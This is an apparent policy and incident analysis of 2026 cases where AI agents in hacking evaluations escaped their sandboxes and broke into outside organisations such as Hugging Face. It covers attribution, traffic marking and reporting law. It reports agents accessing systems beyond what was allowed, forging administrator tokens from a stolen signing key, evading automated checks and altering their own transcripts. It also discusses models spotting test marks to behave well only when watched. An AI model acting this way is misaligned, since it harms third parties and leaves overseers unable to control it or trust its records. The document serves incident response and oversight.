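1. Copy the evidence before cleaning up. Besides the usual logs and disk images, this means the contents of any dead drop and of any relay the victim can lawfully reach. For every credential the intruder touched, record when it was issued, when the intruder first used it and when it stopped working. Ask the companies whose services served as relays to keep their logs.

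2. Write down all the explanations, including somebody's test, and note what would count against each. Ask colleagues, subsidiaries and large customers whether they authorised a penetration test or had an agent working on the affected systems.

3. Separate the rare indicators from the common ones. Random tokens, unusual account names and internal hostnames can produce a meaningful match. The address of a large cloud provider can't.

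4. Send the rare indicators and the time window to the security contacts at AI developers, government institutes, evaluation companies and the maintainers of any benchmark whose name has turned up. Asking all of them at once avoids singling one out. If a hostname belongs to a particular company, call that company directly, and treat it as a possible victim as well as a possible source.

5. State a confidence for each part of the conclusion, with a date, and revise it as answers arrive.

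The victim can send many of these indicators in hashed form. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a fixed-length code, and the same text always gives the same code. A lab can hash the tokens in its own records and look for matches without receiving the victim's secrets. Both sides must hash exactly the same characters, because a stray space or line break changes the whole code.

Hashing protects a long random token but not a network address. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older and more common format, so a computer can hash them all in minutes and find the match. To share addresses and account names, the victim has to either trust the recipient or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties learn which items they have in common and nothing else.

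It also makes sense for the victim to leave a few good indicators out of the query and any public notice, then ask any lab that claims or suspects it was responsible to supply them. A lab that can do so has very probably found the right run. Publicity seekers and mistaken evaluators will not be able to.

The public statement should use the word "adversary" carefully. In its Diamond Model of the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic lists OpenAI's evaluation models as the adversary and OpenAI's own infrastructure among the victims. Both entries are defensible, but a reader could conclude that no organisation had been running the models. A clearer early statement might say that the company has high confidence about which accounts the intruder used, has moderate confidence that an AI agent did most of the work, does not know who operated the agent, and has asked several AI developers to check their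 records.

### What a lab can do when somebody else reports a break-in

A lab that reads about an intrusion by an AI agent should check whether one of its own runs was responsible before considering whether it was also a victim. Most labs will usually find nothing, but the check takes little effort compared with the harm a long delay could do.

An AI developer should begin by preserving the records and pausing any cyber evaluation whose isolation it cannot confirm. These records include logs from package mirrors, proxies and caches, because an agent may leave through one of them. In OpenAI's case, the container's network log would have shown requests to Artifactory, but only the log of Artifactory's outgoing requests would have shown where they went next.

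The lab then searches for the published indicators in its egress logs, which record traffic leaving its network, and in its transcripts and the files its agents produced. If the victim has published none, as Hugging Face had not, the lab can search for the victim's name and domains and ask the victim for other indicators. AI companies use Hugging Face so widely that searching for its name alone will return many innocent results, so the search should concentrate on cyber runs and on credentials the lab never issued. The lab also needs to decode compressed and encoded material before searching, since a plain text search can miss most of what an agent has stored.

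A search that relies only on transcripts could miss the commands that an agent had a reason to hide. Wijk and colleagues found altered transcripts at OpenAI that showed one command when the machine had run a different one. Network logs are a useful check if the agent could not change them.

When the search ends, the lab should tell the victim what it found, even if it found nothing, and which runs and dates it searched. "We searched 95% of our July runs and found nothing" is more useful than "We have no evidence of involvement," which could mean that nobody looked. If the search finds a match, the lab should quickly send the victim the relevant records and keep the exact version of the model. OpenAI shut down the internal research model that had driven most of the attack and moved its files to restricted storage, so it may be possible to replay the model's runs later.

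### Making test traffic recognisable

These searches would be faster if tests were designed to leave identifying marks. OpenAI's report says the controls on its research environment were meant to address, among other risks, "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions." But many workloads shared one Artifactory login by design, so the login could not show which run had made a request.

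**Separate credentials for each run** would let a lab trace a suspicious request on its own systems to a particular run. They add some administrative work but do not change the test. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out, but responders could have identified the run much sooner. Because the agents shared credentials with each other, each credential should work only from the machine it was issued to.

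**Fixed exit addresses** are probably the most useful identifying mark for outsiders. The lab sends all traffic from its evaluation network through a few addresses registered in its own name, so a victim can identify the lab by looking up the address in a public register. The lab also logs which run used each address and when. Every run could have its own address under IPv6, the newer type of internet address, because a single standard block contains 2⁶⁴ of them, but many sites still accept only the older type.

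Published contacts make those addresses more useful. Researchers who scan the whole internet have had this problem for years, because their probes look like the start of an attack. Careful researchers scan from fixed addresses with descriptive names and host a web page there that explains the study and gives a contact for complaints and opt-out requests. An evaluator could publish a similar page with a telephone number that somebody answers even at weekends. The comparison is limited, because a machine's owner can tolerate a harmless probe but still has to remove an agent that has entered the machine.

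Run identifiers label the traffic itself, for example with a code in each web request. The lab's exit proxy can add the code where the agent can't tamper with it, but the proxy has to decrypt any encrypted traffic first, which is intrusive and breaks some software. An agent ID adds proof of who issued the label. The internet standard HTTP Message Signatures already lets a sender sign a web request with a private key, and the receiving site can check the signature against the sender's published key. But few victims keep full copies of incoming requests, so many would have no signature to check when they investigated.

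Criminals can copy a text label. An address is harder to fake. A sender can forge the source of a single packet, but the reply goes to the address's real owner, so the sender can't log in or download anything. A signature is harder still to fake, provided it covers the destination and the time so that nobody can reuse an old one. The lab would need to protect the signing key strongly from its own agents. OpenAI's agents extracted Artifactory's signing key and used it to forge administrator tokens, and a key for agent IDs would be just as attractive a target. A victim that finds a mark therefore has reason to call the lab while keeping its defences in place.

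Evaluators may worry more that the model will recognise a test from the marks. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would then pass, and the lab would learn little about its behaviour elsewhere. Adding the mark at the exit hides it from the agent at first, but an agent with internet access can visit a site that displays each visitor's address and request headers. OpenAI's agents used a public service for testing web requests during their escape. A lab could instead register its addresses under a neutral name and give the list to a national cyber agency or another trusted body, which would answer victims' questions. Victims would wait longer for an answer than with a public register. The secrecy is hardly worth that delay for tests of hacking ability, where the task is usually presented as a contest. It makes more sense for tests of how a model behaves when it believes nobody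 is checking.

The most serious difficulty is that an escaped agent may not carry the marks. OpenAI's agents left through a package mirror and then attacked from other people's machines, so Hugging Face would not have seen a marked address on most of the traffic. The marks would still have helped at the first relay. If the mirror had used the same registered exit as everything else, the logs at Modal and at the screenshot service could have contained an address publicly registered to an OpenAI evaluation, and an investigator who traced the attack back that far would have been able to identify OpenAI as the source.

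Operators of a misconfigured evaluation won't mark a connection that they believe does not exist. The marked exit therefore has to be the only physical way out of the evaluation network, even for tests that are supposed to be offline and tests run by contractors such as Irregular. This setup would have covered Anthropic's incidents and AISI's until the agent turned to a proxy and Tor. The operator could also have easily noticed any traffic from an offline test, because it would have appeared in the exit log the same day.

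## Who was told, when, and what the law requires

None of the tests in 2026 left marks that an outsider could look up, so victims and the public depended on the operators to find and report their own incidents. Operators varied widely in how quickly they discovered the incidents, and somewhat less in how quickly they then reported them.

### Three incidents on one calendar

The table uses the operators' own dates, all from 2026. The Anthropic column covers the three intrusions it announced in July.

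| Step | OpenAI at Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activity against outsiders | 11 July (break-in) | April, day not given | 25 July |
| First internal alert | 27 June, in an earlier run; 19 July for the alert that led to the discovery | None; a review began on 23 July | 28 July |
| Recognised as spillover | 20 July | 24 July | 28 July |
| Victim told | 20 July | 27 July for two; the third not yet reached by 30 July | By 4 August, day not given |
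| Authorities told by the operator | No date given | No date given | No date given |
| Publication | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Full report | 26 August | 9 September | 4 August; second study on 23 October |

| Interval | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activity to recognition | 9 days | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Recognition to telling the victim | Same day | 3 days | 7 days at most |
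| Recognition to publication | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days |
| First activity to publication | 10 days | 91 to 120 days | 10 days |
| Recognition to full report | 37 days | 47 days | 7 days |

OpenAI and AISI both went public ten days after the activity began. AISI noticed the activity after three days and took a week to prepare a detailed account. OpenAI noticed after nine days, published a short account the next day, and left many questions open for five weeks. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear. The day before, its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident.

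OpenAI's nine days become 68 if the count starts on 13 May, when an agent in an unrelated training run used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token. Nine days is the fairer figure for the intrusion itself, but 68 is a better measure of how long OpenAI's agents had been using other people's accounts without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the break-in, not from the day OpenAI knew, which can make the delay sound like concealment. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials.

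The row on authorities has no dates at all. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not said when they first told a regulator or the police. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the European Commission's AI Office before it sent them formal questions. The gap matters less for AISI, which is itself part of a government, but AISI does not say in its account when it told the maintainer whose project the agent attacked. It told OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in that test, on 3 August, six days after stopping the runs and one day before publishing.

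### Why it took so long

Anthropic's delay has the simplest cause, which is that nobody searched the transcripts until July.

OpenAI had alerts, but a hacking test is expected to produce activity that looks like an attack. When a tool flagged a port sweep on 27 June, the responders traced it to an evaluation, which seems to have made it less alarming. OpenAI later said that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. Its new protocol lists behaviours that staff must escalate, such as agents coordinating across separate runs or getting round another company's security. It also specifies who may stop a run and who arranges for the people affected to be notified. If these rules had existed in June, the message board alone would have been grounds for escalation.

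AISI had considered the danger of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier models. AISI says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

Weekends may also have played a part, because agents keep working when fewer people are around to decide whether to stop them. The port sweep, the break-in at Hugging Face and the first unsanctioned activity in AISI's test all happened on Saturdays. Anthropic identified its intrusions on a Friday and told the victims the following Monday.

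Hugging Face, one of the victims, had an intruder's logs and no obvious person to show them to. It went to the police, but there was no list of organisations running this kind of test and no shared mailbox for asking them. According to Tom's Hardware, the models that refused to analyse its logs were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus, so OpenAI's filters were apparently not what slowed the work. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so they had no reason to ask. Anthropic knew the name of the third but could not reach anyone there before publishing its account. This would happen less often if more websites listed a security contact in security.txt, a file kept in a standard place.

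### Publishing before knowing who did it

Hugging Face published its notice three days after the last action it recovered, without naming a culprit. It could reasonably have waited until it knew more, because a notice can warn an intruder who is still inside and first accounts are usually incomplete.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face revised its account. The notice of 16 July mentioned limited internal datasets and service credentials. The reconstruction of 27 July added the findings about customer content, and later edits corrected the length of the campaign and how it described the datasets. On 30 July Hugging Face also corrected its description of the CyberGym application on Modal, which an unknown party, not the benchmark's maintainers, had put online. By then it had been publicly known for nine days that OpenAI was responsible. If Hugging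 Face had named a suspect on 16 July from the same evidence, it could easily have accused a group of academics.

That is an argument for withholding the name, but not for keeping quiet about the break-in. Hugging Face had removed the intruder by 16 July, so it had little to lose by disclosing the attack. It could not have known that the intruder would be identified five days later. In the Olympic Destroyer case, the first American charges came more than two and a half years after the attack.

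Publication also prompted others to investigate. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the day after the notice and made its own announcement on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July in direct response to that announcement. It told Irregular about the faulty setup on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website in the same kind of test. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August, twenty days after Hugging Face's notice. OpenAI might have gone public even if Hugging Face had kept silent, but it would have been under much less pressure to do so.

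Publishing early without attribution therefore looks like the right choice once the intruder is out. Hugging Face could have made the notice more useful by adding a few hashed indicators and a contact address for labs.

### Reporting duties on the victim

Cybersecurity and privacy laws mostly require the organisation whose systems or data were affected to report these incidents, while the newer AI laws require the model's developer to do so. The last column of the table shows whether each rule covers an internal test of an unreleased model.

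| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Is such a test covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | As a cause of the victim's incident |
| GDPR (EU) | Whoever controls the personal data, to a data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | As a cause of the victim's breach |
| SEC rule (US) | Listed companies, in a public filing | Four business days after judging the incident material | Only if the company's own systems or data suffer |
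| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure operators, to the federal cyber agency CISA | 72 hours, once the final rule applies | As a cause of the victim's incident |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, if it meets a narrow definition |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models, to a state office | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California |
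| AI Act (EU) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Disputed |

NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, applies through each member state's own law to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts. A final report on the likely cause is due within a month of the fuller notification.

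The early warning therefore requires a first attribution after a single day. The victim of a stray test can honestly report a suspicion of malice, because the law requires only suspicion and unauthorised access by an unknown intruder justifies it. The victim can correct the cause in the final report. Deciding too early that the intruder was harmless is riskier. For cloud providers and several other digital businesses, an EU regulation of 2024 treats a successful break-in as significant if it is "suspectedly malicious" and could severely disrupt operations. An organisation that dismissed its suspicion might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report under that criterion.

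Motive matters less under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Unauthorised access to personal data is a breach whether or not anyone meant harm. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data is used, must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A host that only stores data for a customer must tell the customer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches.

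Both clocks start when the victim becomes aware of the breach, so a message from the operator can start them. If one of the organisations Anthropic reached on 27 July had been subject to the GDPR, and Claude had taken personal data from it, its 72 hours would have run out on 30 July, the day of Anthropic's announcement. It would not have missed a deadline in the months before Anthropic contacted it, because it did not know about the breach.

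The United States has no general duty to report a break-in. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose incidents that are material to investors, but it defines an incident by harm to the company's own systems and information, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had no listed shares in July. CIRCIA, a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, depends on a final rule that CISA postponed from October 2025 to May 2026, so anyone relying on it should first check that the rule is in force. Every state has a law requiring notice to residents when someone takes certain kinds of personal data, such as social security numbers. This duty also falls on the organisation that held the data.

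An operator that discovers an intrusion in an old transcript could therefore comply with all of these rules without telling the victim. The AI laws don't clearly require the operator to tell the victim either, because the reports they require go to governments.

### Reporting duties on the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the model has been released. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly. The term includes the theft or alteration of model weights, or a loss of control, that leads to death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. Nothing reported about the July intrusions comes close to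 meeting this definition.

The remaining kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes such behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents did try to get past automated checks. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. But OpenAI could reply that the agents broke through controls openly, not deceptively, or that stealing benchmark files shows no increased risk of catastrophe. The first reply is weaker than the second because agents altered some of their own transcripts.

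If the duty applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the incident, 15 days after discovering it on 20 July. The public can't check whether it filed a report. California exempts these reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which gives the state another way to learn about an unreleased model.

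New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it takes effect too late to cover any of these incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have fitted them better, because it covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, provided the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's.

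Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and its infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading a company's private files could meet the fundamental rights criterion if personal data was involved.

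A code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta, is more specific. It gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had to report by 25 July. Because attribution triggers the duty to report, a company that never searches its transcripts, and so doesn't learn of its model's involvement, has no deadline to meet.

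None of these laws fits AISI's case well, because AISI did not develop the models and is part of a government outside the EU. Any duty under the AI laws would fall on Anthropic and OpenAI, which could report only what AISI told them.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models worldwide and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

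*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. Constantin adds that the AI Office had found their voluntary documents insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to the two companies to October, not August. There may have been two rounds, a general one and a later one about the incidents, but this isn't in the accounts.

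As of 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing them and could start in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

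The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, likewise excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. This matters in the main case because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, the model that did most of the work in the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

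There are several replies to the argument that everything before release is exempt. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when it took part, and one agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI could answer that the test used a special configuration unavailable to customers, but turning off a model's filters does not obviously make it a different model. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if the rules applied only after release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to follow the same reasoning.

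There is also a weaker argument that the research exemption does not apply, because it does not cover testing "in real world conditions" and the agents reached the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant their tests to stay inside it.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. That conclusion is persuasive because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If the internal prototype had acted alone, the Commission would have had to rely on the Act's wording about development, despite an express exemption for research. The law would then be weakest for a model that is more capable than anything on sale and is running without its filters. But removing the exemption would subject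 a great deal of ordinary research to regulation. A narrower fix would be to keep the exemption but require a report whenever a test reaches somebody else's systems.

The companies can also argue from timing. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after all the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed from their own tests.

### Attorneys general and Congress

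American officials have mostly responded with letters. Fifteen Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI in early August that its agents' break-ins might have been illegal and ordered it to preserve its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, The Next Web reports. The order to preserve records may prove the most useful step, because only the operator has the transcripts.

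The House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, as IST notes. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking about their security practices. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted both chief executives to testify and to say what other incidents they had failed to catch. That was a good question, since Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only after he had asked. But a letter from a single member of Congress does not compel an answer, and none of these requests obliges a company to search for other incidents.

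### Independent investigation and shared reporting

METR's proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, is the most developed. AI companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading or reviewing the work. METR had already collected 44 such incidents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a May report, so it does not regard the July intrusions as isolated events.

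An investigation of this kind would first establish which models acted, under what conditions, and whether they deceived anyone or would have gone further. It would then look for the cause in training. METR wants investigators to do this by running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests a shorter inquiry first, so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. METR's own review at OpenAI, done with Redwood Research, was much narrower, and METR said it was not a root-cause investigation.

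IST asks what a standard disclosure form should look like, because each operator chose its own level of detail. IST considers AISI's report the most comprehensive and also wants to see the prompts, which would help separate what a model did from what badly written instructions led it to do. The gaps in the timeline above suggest that the form could also include the date of first contact with an outside system, the date the operator told each victim, and the date it told an authority.

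The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has called for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, asked the company for a detailed transcript.

Publishing full transcripts is risky because a transcript of a successful intrusion shows others how to repeat it and may identify the victim. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the organisations concerned. OpenAI refers to one affected service only as Organization 1. The main advantage of METR's approach is that an investigator bound by confidentiality can read such material without exposing anyone, though the public then has to trust the investigator. Secrecy about training data is harder to justify when the question is whether training caused the behaviour,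 and a company can protect its data by letting investigators search it on the company's own machines.

Companies also worry about being sued or prosecuted. According to OpenAI's report, CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist the company's outside lawyers. American courts often let the parties to a lawsuit withhold work done for their lawyers, so a company has a legal motive to organise an investigation this way and to publish less of it. A letter from 15 attorneys general probably strengthened that motive.

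The objection about voluntary disclosure deserves the most weight, because Anthropic's case illustrates it. No law required Anthropic to search its old transcripts, and if it had not, the intrusions might never have come to light. It now faces questions from a senator and probably a formal investigation in Brussels, and other companies will notice that a developer that left its old transcripts unread faces neither. But the same facts show that a voluntary system is unreliable, since it rewards companies for not looking. Requiring developers to search their transcripts after any test in which an agent could have reached the internet would remove that advantage, provided that those who reported promptly also received some protection.

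Existing law offers models for protecting those who report incidents. Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not by itself increase an organisation's liability. In American aviation, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA usually escapes a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded. AI developers could have similar protection when they report stray tests that did no damage, with a full independent investigation for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It is less clear who would lead such an investigation in the United States. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had studied major intrusions for the government.

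Most of these proposals are about informing regulators, researchers or the public. A duty to tell the victim within 72 hours would be simpler than any of them and would matter more to the people affected, who can't change their passwords or warn their customers until they know. The deadline would not have been hard to meet, since OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and Anthropic reached two of its three victims in about three days, including a weekend.

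## What a wrong attribution costs

People can misjudge an agentic intrusion by mistaking a test for an attack or an attack for a test. The first error has a well-documented example. For five days in July 2026, most people who wrote about the break-in at Hugging Face treated it as the work of hostile attackers.

### Five days as proof of hostile attackers

Hugging Face named no culprit in its notice of 16 July, but it concluded that AI-driven offensive tooling "is no longer theoretical" and said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Readers naturally took this to mean that someone hostile had such tools and was using them.

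On 19 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published guidance on "agentic-attacker incidents" in *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026). The next day, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that "attackers" had used an agent to breach the company. Axios saw a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations, but noted that nobody had attributed the attack. The security vendor Secure Blink called the incident the clearest public evidence yet that machine-speed offensive tools had moved beyond research demonstrations. On 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, repeated the story in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026).

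These accounts all went back to one notice from one victim, and ThaiCERT got its version from a news site. An analyst who collected them might have thought that several organisations had reached the same judgment.

A few publications avoided the mistake, perhaps by luck. Check Point Research's weekly threat bulletin for *20th July* (2026) left the incident out, and its bulletin for *27th July* (2026) included it with the correct source. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), attributed the incident to the AI system's "malfunction or misuse". The text was AI-generated, and the phrase was broad enough to include the true explanation.

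Most corrections were new articles that left the old ones unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement. The Cloud Security Alliance named OpenAI's model in its post-mortem of 27 July, but on 11 August the download page for its first note still described an unnamed attacker. Hugging Face published a separate timeline, and its original notice still did not mention OpenAI on 25 November. Someone who finds that notice through a search engine could easily learn only the first version of events.

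CERT-EU, which protects the networks of the EU's institutions, wrote in its *Cyber Brief 26-08* (3 August 2026) that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, but the next sentence begins with "Attackers exploited two code-execution vulnerabilities". The entry appears under the heading "Opportunistic", next to criminals' use of newly found flaws in commercial products. The brief has sections for espionage, crime, disruption and leaks but none for accidents.

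There is no sign that anyone made an expensive decision because of those five days. Most of the advice from that period, such as replacing exposed credentials and having an AI model ready to run locally, was sound regardless of who the intruder was.

The larger risk was to policy, because a false belief about the attacker could have helped bring about a ban on a tool that defenders needed. Axios reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, and Hugging Face had named an unrestricted open-weight model as one of two possible sources of the attack. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the one it used to investigate.

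The right remedy depends on who was responsible for the intrusion. On 23 July US lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their own systems. Such a law would address cases where a developer has lost control of its agents, but it would do little about a criminal running a downloaded model.

### What relabelling does to the numbers

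CERT-EU's brief also lists two hostile campaigns in which AI did much of the work. In one, called JADEPUFFER, an AI-driven intruder encrypted and deleted a victim's data and left a ransom demand. In the other, probably linked to China, intruders used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek against government systems in Asia. Suppose an analyst counts both as agentic intrusions and keeps a running total of the cases reported in July.

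| Cases reported in July 2026 | On 20 July | After OpenAI's announcement | After Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stray tests | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All cases in which agents entered outside systems | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The analyst's first estimate of the hostile rate was 50% too high, but that error is small compared with how much counts this low vary by chance. If hostile cases occur independently at a steady rate, three in a month are compatible with a true rate of 0.6 to 8.8 a month, and two with a rate of 0.2 to 7.2.

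The correction makes more difference to the narrower category of hostile swarms that spread through several internal clusters of a major AI platform, where the July count fell from one to zero. A board that had approved a budget because such attacks had begun would have been relying on a single misclassified case.

Relabelling an incident does not weaken the evidence of what agents can do, because one confirmed case is enough to show a capability. The research firm Forrester noted that the models were only trying to solve an evaluation, yet they still produced a zero-day exploit and broke into another company.

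The correction changes who is known to have the capability. If the first attribution had been right, some criminal or government would already have had agents this good. After the correction, the only known owner was OpenAI, which had switched off its filters and was running tens of thousands of agents. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* thought open models were only months from matching those agents. If they are right, defenders can keep their long-term plans but should lower their estimate of how many such attacks will come next month.

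### Two earlier false alarms

Mistakes of this kind are much older than AI agents. In February 1998, intruders got into US military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. American forces were then gathering in the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, later told Congress that the timing and the links to internet providers in the Gulf region led many to believe Iraq was responsible. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyberwar.

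The investigation, called Solar Sunrise, led instead to two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and young hackers in Israel, one of whom had been teaching the teenagers. FBI agents searched the teenagers' homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the Air Force noticed the first intrusions.

The United States did not retaliate against Iraq, so the false belief mainly took up investigators' time and caused some alarm at the top of government. It could have done more harm, because for most of those three weeks the president was considering air strikes on the country his officials suspected. The United Nations reached an agreement with Iraq only two days before the searches. The intrusions also did some good. The military's networks really were weak, regardless of who had broken in, and the Pentagon set up a joint task force later that year to defend them.

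The second false alarm came from a test. In August 2018 the security company Lookout found a copy of the login page for VoteBuilder, the Democratic Party's voter database, and warned the Democratic National Committee. The hosting company took the page down and the committee called the FBI. Russian intelligence had stolen the committee's emails two years earlier and the midterm elections were less than three months away, so officials reasonably feared another attack. The committee's security chief, Bob Lord, publicly urged the Trump administration to do more to protect the country's voting systems.

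Within about a day, Lord announced that the page was part of a phishing test that the committee had not authorised. The Michigan Democratic Party had arranged it with outside helpers without telling the national party. The mistake took up a day's work for the FBI and several companies. It also caused some embarrassment, because an appeal to the government had rested partly on a threat that did not exist.

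Both mistakes did little harm because the people involved had taken only steps they could undo. Removing a fake login page was right no matter who had built it. The public statement was harder to retract, and an air strike would have been impossible to reverse.

### If the agents had been Chinese

Schneier asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, and predicted "an international crisis". For *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, about a foreign state that broke in on purpose. Chaudhry expected the United States to treat the intruder as a threat group, with an indictment or sanctions to follow. Schneier's scenario is a better test of whether people would have read the same evidence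 differently, because it changes only the nationality, while KQED's also changes the intent.

If a Chinese company's hostname had appeared among Hugging Face's evidence instead of OpenAI's, many people would probably have taken it as confirmation of what they already expected. A wrong attribution would also have been harder to correct. OpenAI and Hugging Face, two American companies that already did business with each other, settled the question by comparing credentials, and OpenAI then let outside investigators read its transcripts. A Chinese lab might have been afraid to come forward, and American officials would have had reason to doubt any transcripts it handed over, even genuine ones.

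Even so, a military confrontation seems unlikely. The nearest real case is GTG-1002, which Anthropic blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group, and no international crisis followed. In July 2026 the EU formally blamed Turla, a group linked to Russian intelligence, for breaking into Austria's foreign ministry in 2019 and 2020. Austria summoned the Russian ambassador in response.

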